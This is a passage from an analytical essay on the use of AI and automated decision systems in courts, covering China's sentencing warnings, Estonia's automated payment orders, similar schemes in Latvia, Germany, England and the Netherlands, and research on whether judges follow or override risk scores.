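The pressure that Luo describes can change a sentence without anyone forbidding a ruling. Novak's judge can give him 17 months and go on to her next case, but if she gives him 15, she has to write an explanation, wait for an answer and perhaps get a reputation for being difficult. She may still choose 15 when she feels strongly. In a close case she probably won't, and the program will have added two months to his sentence.

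There is little evidence of how often this happens. Luo's summary doesn't give the number of courts or interviews, how often warnings appear, or how many judges change their rulings after one. It also gives no figures to support broad conclusions, such as that appeals are becoming less meaningful. The Supreme People's Court reports that the appeal rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2025 and treats this as a sign of better judging. A falling rate would fit either account, since people appeal less both when they are satisfied and when they expect to lose.

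Other evidence supports the general picture. Papagianneas (2024), in *Smart Courts, Smart Justice?*, examines platforms in Jiangxi province and the city of Yibin as examples of automated intervention in judges' work. He lost access to the field and had to rely mainly on documents, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to check what happens inside these courts. Shanghai's courts describe supervision as the starting point of their "digital court". The Shanghai High People's Court's *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, a tender for new software, says the project began in 2023 with programs that flagged defects in cases, and that the next phase would extend it to helping judges.

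France made it a crime for outsiders to compare individual judges' decisions. In China, the courts make a related comparison themselves, and a judge's superiors may see the result.

Chinese court leaders reviewed their judges' cases long before the software existed, and misconduct gave them reason to. In 2025 the authorities disciplined 995 local court staff for abusing their power over trials and enforcement. A fixed threshold may be fairer than a superior who reads only the drafts of judges he distrusts. The software mainly makes it possible to check every draft, which a division head could not do.

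### A program that reaches the prosecutor first

In criminal cases, software can influence a sentence before the judge sees the file. Shanghai's "206" system, which the city's High Court developed with the company iFlytek, serves prosecutors as well as judges. It uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him, to compare a case with past verdicts and recommend a sentence.

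In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin studied the system using data from Shanghai's prosecution service. Cases took 23 percent less time when prosecutors used it. Judges accepted 75.8 percent of the sentencing recommendations prosecutors made with the system's help and 65.6 percent of those made without it.

Better recommendations are one possible explanation for the higher acceptance rate. Another is that the system also recommends sentences to judges, so a judge may agree with the prosecutor because both have seen the same prediction. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence of a good recommendation than if they had reached the same figure independently. Prosecutors may also have used the system more often in routine cases, which are quicker and easier to agree on. Wu and Lin's summary doesn't show that the cases with and without the system were otherwise alike.

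Their fieldwork points to three problems. Prosecutors found it hard to depart from a recommendation once they had seen it, even when the facts called for something else. Prosecutors and judges could blame the system, or its developer, if a sentence turned out to be wrong. Defence lawyers had no access to the system and often didn't know that the prosecutor had used it.

The last problem is especially serious in plea negotiations. About 87 percent of Chinese criminal cases now use a procedure in which the suspect admits guilt in return for leniency. Wu and Lin describe how a prosecutor might tell a suspect that the system predicts three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end if he pleads guilty. If Novak were that suspect, his lawyer could not check whether the program had counted an old arrest as a conviction, whereas Loomis at least received the answers that went into his score.

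The 2022 Opinions do little about this because they regulate the courts, and prosecutors belong to a separate hierarchy. By the time the judge makes the decision that Article 5 reserves to her, Novak has already pleaded guilty because of a prediction, and under Chinese law she should generally accept the prosecutor's recommendation.

Wu and Lin propose that judges form an initial opinion before they consult AI, and that the defence have access to the same tools. Shenzhen's judges already form an opinion first, at least when they use the model to write reasons. This practice would reduce anchoring on the machine's answer, but it would not address Liu and Li's worry that a judge becomes too attached to her own.

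### The top court's statements in 2026

On March 9, 2026, Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature that the courts would develop AI cautiously and keep it in an assisting role. He added that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported this as a red line for AI in the courtroom.

In the same paragraph of his report, Zhang said that the courts' new national platform let them supervise every case from start to finish. According to an annex, the platform moves management from supervision after the event to warnings during a case and prevention beforehand. Court leaders reviewed 14.163 million cases in 2025, equal to 39 percent of all cases Chinese courts concluded. Zhu (2026), in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*, identifies this review as a particular concern of Zhang's. In the system Zhang described,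 judges carry the responsibility, and their superiors can detect a problem before the judges rule.

In September the court published 24 articles on disputes that involve AI, such as defamation by a chatbot. The articles mostly give judges rules to apply to others. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that parties who prepare court filings with AI must verify the laws and cases they cite, disclose that they used AI and take responsibility for the result. These duties fall on parties and lawyers. The 2022 Opinions don't clearly require a court to disclose its own use of AI, so a judge might draft a judgment with a language model and not have to tell the parties.

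Article 22 of the September document also directs courts to make full use of the national case library to promote uniform rulings, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (People's Court Daily, 2026). Like the 2022 Opinions, the September document is a policy document and creates no new law, though Zhao notes that such documents carry considerable authority in practice.

The most relevant rules, the Supreme People's Court's new opinions on AI-assisted trials, are still a draft. In November 2026 the court consulted legislators, scholars, lawyers and government departments on them. *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), the court's own account, reports a consensus that judges must lead, technology must assist, and courts must never pursue efficiency alone. The last point is a sensible correction to the publicity about Shenzhen's 744 cases. Some participants wanted a separate chapter of prohibitions, and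 one suggested asking more front-line judges for their views. Li, the co-author of the Shenzhen study, was one of the speakers.

### Human decisions or human blame?

On a favourable reading, China's rule works. In Shenzhen a judge chooses the outcome before the model writes anything, and the city's guide tells developers to block suggested judgments. Judges may ignore a recommended sentence. If their own sentence triggers a warning, they are asked to explain it, which is reasonable when, for example, one burglar would get 15 months and others got 24. Defendants also have an interest in consistency, and a judge who can defend an unusual sentence to her division head can probably defend it to an appeal court.

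On a less favourable reading, the rule mainly settles who takes the blame. The software makes some rulings easier to issue than others, but the judge remains responsible for all of them. She can't blame the program if she follows a bad prediction, because she was free to reject it, and if she rejects a good one, there is a record of the warning she overrode. Still, following the program takes less time and means she made the same choice as other judges who followed it.

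Each reading is more convincing for some parts of judging than for others. The evidence from Shenzhen supports the favourable reading on deciding who wins, but only if judges consider their first decisions as carefully as the published sequence implies. The courts have handed over the first draft of the reasons, which judges then edit. The less favourable reading fits sentencing best, because a sentence is a number that a program can predict, compare and flag. It is harder to calculate how far a judge's decision to believe a witness departs from the norm.

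The text of the Opinions also gives some support to the less favourable reading. The top court expressly allowed AI output to be used for supervision and encouraged courts to build the warnings, when it could have limited the output to the judge's own use or given her a right to switch the warnings off. The judge still makes the decision legally, and in an ordinary case she may make it in practice too. But her freedom to depart from the program's output depends on her superiors, who can make deviations more or less unwelcome without amending Article 5.

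Chinese courts have the data to measure how strongly the warnings affect judges. If a platform issues a warning whenever a sentence is more than 30 percent below the prediction, researchers could count the sentences on each side of that threshold. If judges ignored the warnings, there would be about as many sentences 31 percent below the prediction as 29 percent below. Many sentences just inside the threshold and few just outside it would show that judges were adjusting their rulings to avoid warnings.

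## What did Estonia automate, and what else have machines been allowed to decide?

China's top court insists that only judges decide, however much software they use. Estonia has a largely automatic procedure for debts that nobody disputes. It also has a reputation for having built a robot judge, but its government denies ever having planned one. Other countries have automated work similar to Estonia's debt procedure, usually on the assumption that people who don't object have no reason to.

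### The robot judge story

On March 25, 2019, Wired reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design a "robot judge". According to Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, which relayed the report, the system would analyse the documents in claims of less than €7,000 and reach a decision, which the parties could appeal to a human judge. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the story within days.

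Later accounts described the project as further along than earlier ones had. Wired and the first outlets to repeat its story described a plan, but Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* says that the ministry and Velsberg "developed and piloted" the software during 2019. It calls this by far the world's biggest change in bringing AI into the judiciary. None of these accounts names a case that the software decided.

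Almost three years after the Wired article, the Estonian Ministry of Justice published *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), which calls the article misleading and denies that there was ever such a project "or even an ambition" in the Estonian public sector. The ministry was not developing a robot to replace judges, for small claims or court cases in general.

The ministry's late denial doesn't prove that no official ever discussed the idea with a reporter. It is also narrower than its title suggests. In the same statement, the ministry said it wanted to automate steps in every type of court procedure, including procedural decisions where possible, and that its payment order procedure could become "autonomous". Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) quotes Villu Kõve, the chief justice of Estonia's Supreme Court, as saying in 2020 that AI might one day handle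 some standard matters from beginning to end, with people stepping in only for disputes and appeals.

Estonian officials did want machines to produce some court orders, but in matters that involve no discretion. Wired had instead described a machine that would weigh two sides' documents and choose a winner. The story may be partly based on payment orders, though the reported limit of €7,000 doesn't match theirs. The limit for payment orders rose from €6,400 to €8,000, according to NJORD Law's *The new year brings changes in the expedited procedure*.

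Härmand (2023), a judge in Tallinn, reported in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* that a web search for "robot judge" returned 58.9 million results. The closest thing to a robot judge in her survey of other countries was Xiaozhi, an assistant used in Chinese courts for cases such as private loans. It lists the factual questions to clear up, arranges the evidence into a chain and formulates the judgment, none of which Estonia's payment order system does. A human judge operates Xiaozhi but, from the descriptions Härmand found, seemed to have little room to change its questions.

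### One debt, from application to order

Suppose Peter Novak, the invented burglar, lives in Estonia and has stopped paying his phone bill. The phone company claims €600, plus €90 in interest and fees.

The company applies online. It briefly describes why Novak owes the money and what evidence it could produce at trial, but it doesn't have to attach any of it. Every application in the country goes to one department, in the Haapsalu courthouse of Pärnu County Court.

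The next step is to check that the claim qualifies. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order*, last updated in January 2025, the main conditions are that:

- the claim is for a sum of money and, with a few exceptions, arises from a contract;
- it does not exceed €8,000, including interest and fees;
- the interest and fees do not exceed the main debt;
- the debt is already due; and
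- the debtor is not bankrupt.

A program can check most of these from the boxes on a form. No one checks whether Novak really made the calls. Vutt explains in a 2011 analysis for the Supreme Court that courts grant applications without examining whether creditors have proved their claims. The original bill would have required courts to refuse applications that would fail even if everything in them were true. Parliament did not adopt that clause in its original form, although a debtor can now appeal on the ground that a claim is clearly unfounded.

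If the application passes, the court sends Novak a proposal to pay €690, with a form for objecting. He has 15 days to respond, or 30 if he receives it abroad. There are then four possibilities:

- He pays, and the matter ends.
- He objects. He needn't give reasons, and the claim becomes an ordinary case before a judge, unless the company asked in advance to drop it at that point.
- He admits part of the debt. The court orders him to pay that part and hears the rest as an ordinary case.
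- He does nothing. The court orders him to pay the full €690.

If Novak doesn't respond, the resulting order is enforceable, so a bailiff can collect the money. He has another 15 days to appeal, but not just because he disagrees with the claim. He can argue only that the proposal didn't reach him in time through no fault of his own, that he had a good reason for not objecting, or that the claim was clearly unfounded or didn't meet the conditions for the procedure.

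### How much of this is automatic

Härmand dates the semi-automatic procedure to 2006, long before language models. In 2022 the ministry said court officials ran it with a system that tracked deadlines and generated and sent all the documents. Staff still looked up some debtors' addresses by hand, and nobody had to sign the results. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that the computer generates and issues the orders, while people handle tasks such as deciding which court has jurisdiction and making sure the debtor receives the papers. IDEAL, a research project on the cross-border enforcement of judgments, reports that a judge, an assistant judge or the information system itself may issue an order.

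The program decides very little, though its output has considerable force. It is a fixed-rule program of the simplest kind, which checks whether the debtor has stayed silent. Parliament decided in advance what happens in that case, and the creditor names the amount. The program doesn't find facts or interpret the contract.

But the result is a court decision. Härmand argues that an automatically generated order counts as a judgment under EU law because it resolves the case, so a creditor could have it recognised in another member state. The official description of the procedure doesn't expressly tell the parties that a computer produces the decision.

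The numbers are large for a country of about 1.4 million people. Luha, an analyst at the justice ministry, reports that the courts received 31,120 payment order applications in 2025, compared with 37,538 other civil matters. They disposed of 33,934 applications about ordinary debts that year, with the following results:

| Result | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Application granted | 21,451 | 63% |
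| Moved to ordinary proceedings | 7,497 | 22% |
| Closed | 4,236 | 12% |
| Dismissed | 750 | 2% |

Payment order cases took 60 days on average, while ordinary lawsuits that ended in a decision on the merits took 385. The comparison overstates the automatic procedure's speed advantage, because difficult cases leave it as soon as somebody objects, but the difference explains why creditors like it.

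### Has Estonia widened the automation?

In the first phase of the courts' development plan for 2024 to 2030, AI would help with translation, transcription, anonymising documents and some drafting. In the second, it would manage simpler procedures, analyse evidence and prepare draft decisions, especially in standardised cases, but judges would keep final responsibility. The courts already have a transcription program, Salme, which is reportedly about 92 percent accurate, and clerks correct its transcripts where necessary.

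The legislation has been less ambitious. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, passed a reform in June 2026 to speed up the courts. Its announcement describes changes such as letting administrative courts decide clear-cut cases without a hearing, but mentions no new automated rulings.

ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports, however, that the courts agreed to stop handling consumer credit claims through the payment order procedure for the time being. Judges had noticed that many of these claims came from lenders who had not properly checked whether the borrower could repay. Härmand, who heads her court's civil division, explained that "we're just creating more debtors". The payment order department disposed of 58 percent fewer consumer credit claims in 2025 than in 2023.

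Creditors disliked the change. In ERR News' *Suspension of payment order processing challenges quick loan business model*, a debt collection executive warned that manual handling becomes "extremely expensive for the debtor" and that his industry's workload could grow tenfold. He has an obvious interest, but he is right that debtors often pay for slower procedures. The banks' association told a Riigikogu committee in May 2026 that the proposed changes ran ahead of the EU Court of Justice's case law and that other member states had not introduced a similar ban.

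### Latvia and Germany

Latvia has gone further than Estonia, with much less publicity. On May 21, 2026, its parliament voted to fully automate the country's procedure for undisputed debts. According to the Saeima's *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated* (2026), courts can adopt these decisions "without individual assessment by a judge in each case". The law took effect on July 1 and covers debts of up to €15,000.

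The Saeima, Latvia's parliament, said that judges in these cases were already applying criteria that the law clearly defined. If so, automation replaces little judgment. The justice ministry said that automation applies only if nobody disputes the debt or the debtor has had the chance to object. Parliament also extended the time debtors have to object from 14 days to 30, and let the court correct errors in an automated decision, either on its own initiative or when a party asks. These protections suggest that legislators expected some debtors to miss the letter and some decisions to be wrong.

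For decades, Germany has allowed courts to process applications for payment orders by machine. Section 689 of its code of civil procedure permits this, and under it the court should deal with machine-processed applications by the next working day. The law gives the work to judicial officers rather than judges, and computers handle routine applications.

The German procedure has no general upper limit on the amount claimed. A debtor has two weeks to object to the first order and doesn't have to give reasons. If he doesn't object, the creditor can ask for an enforcement order, which the debtor then has another two weeks to challenge. The first order must include a notice that the court has not examined whether the creditor is entitled to the money. This is a good rule, since a debtor who receives a letter from a court may well assume that a judge has reviewed and accepted the claim.

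German courts also had to deal with bad loans. In 1987 the Federal Court of Justice held that a lender could lose the right to enforce a payment order if, when it chose that procedure, it could have recognised that an ordinary court would reject its claim under an extortionate loan contract. The legislature later closed the procedure to consumer credit whose annual rate is more than twelve percentage points above a reference rate. A program can apply that exclusion because it depends on two numbers. Estonia's problem is harder, since a lender may charge a moderate rate and still have lent to someone who plainly couldn't repay.

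### A criminal conviction without a magistrate

The British Parliament authorised automated convictions in the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022. The scheme covers England and Wales and is open only to adults and companies charged with minor offences that can't lead to prison and that ministers have listed. The government first proposed including travelling on a train or tram without a ticket and fishing without a licence.

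A defendant who chooses the online procedure pleads guilty and agrees to an automatic conviction and penalty. The system then records the conviction and imposes a fine the government fixed in advance, along with any costs and compensation. No magistrate considers the case, though a magistrates' court can later set aside a conviction it thinks unjust.

After the Act passed, ministers still had to bring the provision into force and choose the offences it would cover. Two years later, no court was yet convicting people this way.

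This goes further than automating a payment order because the result is a criminal conviction, but the safeguard is better. The machine acts only on an express plea. If someone ignores the letter, the case goes to a magistrate, who must consider the evidence.

A plea can still be mistaken. Suppose a passenger boards a train without a ticket because the only machine at the station is broken. That may be a defence, but she may not know it, and she has little reason to find out when she can finish the matter online in five minutes for a known sum. A magistrate reading her explanation might notice the defence. A fixed fine also isn't adjusted to what the person earns, which courts in England usually treat as an important part of sentencing.

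### Arbitration by software

The private Dutch arbitration service e-Court tried to handle unpaid bills the way state courts handle payment orders. Health insurers named it in their standard terms to decide disputes over premiums. A customer who received a claim had a month to choose the ordinary courts instead. If she did nothing, e-Court could issue an award against her, and the insurer then asked a state court for permission to enforce it.

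In January 2018, journalists and debt advisers criticised the service, reporting that it decided cases largely by computer and that customers didn't understand what they had supposedly agreed to. E-Court denied that it was a robot judge and said human arbitrators were responsible for the awards. The state courts paused applications for enforcement while they considered asking the Dutch Supreme Court for guidance, and insurers stopped sending in cases.

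The service had problems beyond the dispute over who wrote the awards. Even a careful human arbitrator's authority would have come from a clause that most customers had never read. The creditor also chose and paid for the service, so it had a reason to prefer one that decided cheaply and in its favour. A state payment order has a form of the first problem, since the debtor doesn't choose that procedure either, but at least the creditor can't choose a friendlier court.

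The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator drafts awards in construction disputes for a human to finalise. Both sides have to agree to use it, but they disagree about the substance of the dispute, such as whether a builder finished a roof properly. Drafting an award in such a case is much closer to judging than anything Estonia has automated.

The human arbitrator's review matters legally as well as for accuracy, since a Quebec court has annulled an award whose arbitrator had apparently let a program do his reasoning. The association has therefore delegated the drafting but left the decision, at least formally, to a human.

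### What these arrangements have in common

People often defend these procedures on four grounds: nobody disputes the case, the amount is fixed, the parties have consented, and anyone who is unhappy can reach a human. None of these features is present in the same form in every procedure.

| Procedure | What replaces a judge's finding | Who sets the amount | How to reach a human |
|---|---|---|---|
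| Estonian payment order | Silence for 15 days | The creditor, up to €8,000 | Object without reasons |
| Latvian payment order | Silence for 30 days | The creditor, up to €15,000 | Object, or ask the court to correct an error |
| German payment order | Silence after two separate orders | The creditor, with no general limit | Object to either order |
| Online conviction in England and Wales | A guilty plea | The government, in advance | Refuse the online procedure, or ask a court to set the conviction aside |
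| E-Court | A contract clause and a month's silence | The creditor | Choose the state courts in time |
| AI arbitrator | Nothing, because a human adopts the award | The arbitrator, on the evidence | Automatic in every case |

A fixed amount is a weaker safeguard when the creditor supplies the figure. The government sets the sum for the English train passenger, and a prosecutor can't increase it. But the phone company entered Novak's €690 on a form, and if it counted the same month twice, the program would order him to pay for that month twice. The rule that fees may not exceed the main debt limits one kind of abuse, but it doesn't prevent errors in the main debt.

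Payment orders don't require the debtor's consent. The creditor decides whether to use the procedure, and the debtor can leave it only by objecting. EU data protection law doesn't require consent either, because Article 22 of the GDPR lets a statute authorise automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards. In Estonia the main safeguard is the right to object.

So for payment orders, the first and last features matter far more than the others, and they are really the same feature. The law treats a case as undisputed because the debtor could have reached a human and didn't.

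### Why a debtor might say nothing

Silence is good evidence of agreement when people understand the letter, know whether they have a defence, and can object easily. Many of the 21,451 Estonian applications granted in 2025 probably met these conditions. Most people who don't pay a phone bill do owe the money, and a full trial would only add costs to their debt.

The program treats Novak's failure to object as agreement, but he might have other reasons for not objecting. He might put official envelopes in a drawer because he is ashamed of his debts. He might read the proposal and believe that the court has already decided, or think that he needs a lawyer or a good argument when an objection without reasons would be enough. Or he might not know that he has a defence.

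Estonia's Supreme Court warned the legislature of this problem in 2014. It said that people who take quick loans typically have little legal knowledge, so the law might fail to protect many of the people it was meant for (quoted in Tarvis and Volens 2025, *Tarbijakrediidi aktuaalsed probleemid*). The court was especially concerned about proceedings in which the debtor takes no part.

The statistics are some evidence of the same thing. The department also handles child maintenance claims, and 37 percent of those moved to ordinary proceedings in 2025, compared with 22 percent of debt claims. A parent who gets a maintenance claim usually knows what he has paid and whether he disagrees, while a borrower may not know what checks a lender had to make. The evidence is weak because maintenance claims may simply be more disputable, and because cases can be closed or moved for reasons the totals don't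 show.

In 2026 Estonia's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the right to object is enough. EU Law Radar's *Case C-572/26, Kangi* sets out the questions, which concern a consumer loan. Before granting credit, a lender must assess under EU law whether the consumer can repay it. An Estonian court handling a payment order may not examine whether the lender did so, and nobody examines it when the order is enforced.

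The Estonian judges listed points for and against the procedure. In its favour, the consumer can object without giving reasons, and a judge in an ordinary case may then examine the loan without being asked. Against it, the papers sent to the consumer contain nothing about whether or how the lender assessed his finances, and he may fail to object because he doesn't know this matters. He also risks paying considerably higher costs if he objects and loses.

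The last point makes silence even harder to interpret. Suppose a lender claims €800 on a loan, and the borrower thinks he has a 30 percent chance of defeating the whole claim. If objecting and losing would add €400 in costs, his expected saving from objecting is €240 (30 percent of €800), but his expected loss is €280 (70 percent of €400). He may sensibly keep quiet about a defence he believes in. The figures are invented, but any procedure that makes objecting expensive will produce some such silence.

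The case is still pending. EU Law Radar expects trouble for Estonia because of *OPR-Finance* (2020), in which the Court of Justice held that national courts must check the lender's assessment on their own initiative. It also held that the penalty for a missing assessment may not depend on the consumer raising the point within a limitation period, which was three years in that case. A 15-day deadline seems harder to defend, although Estonia could answer that its consumers only have to object, without identifying the defence.

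### Would a human in Haapsalu help?

Having a judge review every payment order would achieve little under the present rules. The judge would see the same form the program sees, without the loan contract or the lender's records, and the law would not let her ask whether the lender had checked the borrower's income. Germany's notice that the court hasn't examined the claim would still be accurate if a judge signed the order.

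The weakness is therefore more in what the procedure leaves out than in the machine. A legislature that wants to protect borrowers has to require more evidence or close the procedure to certain claims. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (2026) has been studying how courts should check for unfair contract terms and review lenders' assessments in these cases, and what follows if they don't.

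Some of that checking could also be automatic. Lenders asked for clear automatic checks of responsible lending, according to Baltic News' *Payday lenders do not fear collapse after courts stop processing payment orders*. A program could refuse any application that doesn't state the borrower's income and existing debts on the day of the loan. It could also reject loans whose monthly payments exceeded some share of that income. But if the lender had relied on an old payslip or ignored signs of gambling, somebody would have to find facts and apply the law to decide whether its assessment was good enough.

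People can notice a problem that shows up only across many orders. Judges and court staff saw enough of these loans to suspect that lenders were breaking the rules, and they stopped the procedure although no debtor had asked them to. A program that checks only deadlines and amounts would have kept issuing orders. A fully automated system like Latvia's needs another way to catch such problems. The court could draw 200 of its orders at random each year, obtain the full files from the creditors, and have a judge decide each case as if the debtor had objected. The legislature might reasonably accept the error rate for small debts if the judge rejected five of the claims, but if she rejected 60, a debtor's silence would clearly be a poor substitute for a hearing.

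## Does the human who keeps the last word really decide?

Most courts and legislatures that restrict AI still let judges consult it, as long as a person makes the decision. That requirement protects the parties only if the person is willing and able to disagree with the tool. Human checks can be weak even when no AI is involved.

Unlike Estonia, Los Angeles has people check claims against debtors who never respond. Companies that buy old debts must meet more than a dozen legal requirements, such as proving that they own the debt. Court staff spend an average of four minutes on a file of about 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases that creditors had won by default. In 4 percent the court should have refused judgment, in 10 percent it should have awarded less, and in 32 percent the creditor should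 first have corrected its papers. The sample included 92 requests for judgment. Six had defects serious enough for refusal, but the court had refused none of the six.

### Following too readily and overriding badly

A judge advised by an algorithmic tool can make a mistake by accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. Legislators mostly worry about the first mistake, which automation bias makes more likely, but the second can do as much damage.

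Suppose three judges each decide whether to release or detain the same 100 defendants. A tool gives them a recommendation for each defendant, and 80 of its recommendations are right. Judge Adams follows all 100 recommendations and makes 20 mistakes.

In this example, 80 of the tool's 100 recommendations are right. Judge Baker overrides 30 of the 100, but chooses them no better than chance. Her overrides correct about 6 errors and introduce about 24, so she gets about 62 decisions right (80 + 6 − 24). Judge Clark also overrides 30, but she is good at spotting the tool's mistakes. Her overrides correct 18 errors and introduce 12, so she gets 86 decisions right (80 + 18 − 12).

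Baker and Clark agree with the tool equally often, and both clearly make their own decisions. But defendants would be better off with Adams, who follows it blindly, than with Baker. Overriding the tool improves decisions only if more than half of the overridden recommendations are wrong, which is hard when the tool is wrong only one time in five.

### Kentucky and Virginia

Economists have studied the effects of American judges' use of risk scores, and most of the main findings date from before 2025. Reformers often hoped the scores would reduce the number of people in jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reviewed reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that this depends crucially on how judges use the scores. Kentucky made them a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson found that releases rose only a little, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

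Advice can also change decisions without telling the judge anything new. Kentucky's judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. From then on they also received a recommendation of lenient bail, but only if the score was below a cut-off. Albright (2023) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, and found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even where the algorithm's predictions had stayed the same. This is compatible with Stevenson's result, because bail terms in marginal cases can change a lot while the total number of people released changes little.

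Albright's explanation is that judges get less blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation. If the judge releases Peter Novak, the invented burglar, and he breaks into another garage, she can say she followed the official advice. She may have read his file carefully and still followed the advice to protect herself, so reminding her that the tool makes mistakes would not help much.

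The 2023 version of the study also found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed the advice more than others. This can happen even if no judge treats the two groups differently, as long as the judges who most often follow the advice have more white defendants.

Virginia introduced a sentencing score in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but that neither public safety nor the incarceration rate detectably improved. A 2019 version of the study reported that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

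This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool counts youth against them, whereas judges have long treated it as a reason for a milder sentence. If the only aim is to predict crime, these judges overrode the tool badly. But a sentence also has to reflect blame, and by that standard they may have been right.

Other departures are harder to defend. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores, reports that Virginia's judges tended to depart from the advice toward longer sentences when the defendant was Black. It also cites a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that if judges had always followed the tool, fewer people would have gone to prison and slightly more would have reoffended.

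### Who overrides well?

Bail is a better setting for testing overrides, because the judge's task is closer to pure prediction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023) studied 62 judges in one American city. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases more or less at random, and some judges released more people than others. The researchers could therefore use the lenient judges' cases to estimate what the defendants whom strict judges detained would have done.

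Ninety percent of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have done. Most of them, like Judge Baker, did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The judges had information that the algorithm lacked, and the better ones seem to have used it differently. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge. But only about six of the 62 judges, or ten percent, were in the better group, so this is weak evidence for what other judges should look for.

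Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges better at deciding when to follow an algorithm's advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of misconduct before trial hardly changed.

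### The Dane County trial

In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers including Kosuke Imai and James Greiner randomly chose which bail hearings would include the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. A formula turned the score into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit.

Their first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect. It found signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky, but no substantial effect on racial differences.

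The follow-up study, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), compares decisions in 1,891 cases with the tool's recommendations. The researchers knew the recommendation in every case, even when the judge did not see it.

| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool was stricter | 20.7% | 17.1% |
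| Judge was stricter | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges agreed with the tool three-quarters of the time when they saw its advice and 70 percent of the time when they didn't, so the advice raised agreement by less than six percentage points. It moved some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it, and the overall use of cash bail barely changed.

Random assignment let the researchers test whether the decisions had improved, even though they lacked the same information as Angelova and colleagues. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, of whom an unknown number, *u*, would reoffend if released on a signature bond. Without advice, the judge sets cash bail for 25 people and releases 75, of whom 10 reoffend. The other *u* − 10 potential reoffenders must be among the 25, so 35 − *u* people got cash bail unnecessarily. Adding the 10 mistaken releases gives 45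 − *u* errors.

Suppose that with advice the judge again sets cash bail for 25 people, but only 8 of those released reoffend. The same calculation gives 41 − *u* errors. Nobody knows *u*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when we compare them, and the advice has prevented about four errors.

In the actual trial, seeing the tool's advice did not change the judges' error rate. The tool on its own predicted missed court dates and new violent crime less accurately than the judges did, mostly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved. So judges who overrode it were often right, unlike most of the judges in Angelova's city. Whether human discretion helps seems to depend on both the tool and the judge.

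A trial like this may also underestimate the effect of a tool that a court adopts for every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who become more responsive to advice as they see it in a larger share of their cases. In Dane County, judges saw it in only about half of theirs. The model shows how this could distort a trial's results, but it doesn't establish that this happened in Dane County.

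Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research so far that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that there is no sign that judges rely on them too much. But the good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them in the United States.

Officials elsewhere have deferred more to algorithms. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, cite figures on RisCanvi, a program that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although fewer than two in ten of the prisoners it rated high-risk reoffended. The program gives its assessment first, and the official then confirms or modifies it. An American judge, by contrast, usually gets a score along with arguments from both sides.

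### Judges and law students with language models

Research on how judges use language models is much newer. In a Northwestern University survey of 112 federal judges, more than 60 percent had used at least one of a set of popular AI tools in their work, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). Judge Rodriguez of the Western District of Texas, who co-wrote the survey, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well, after he has decided the case.

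In the largest experiment, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first got access to JudgeGPT, a chatbot linked to Pakistani judgments and statutes, and six lectures on using it. The second got the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and the third got only the general course.

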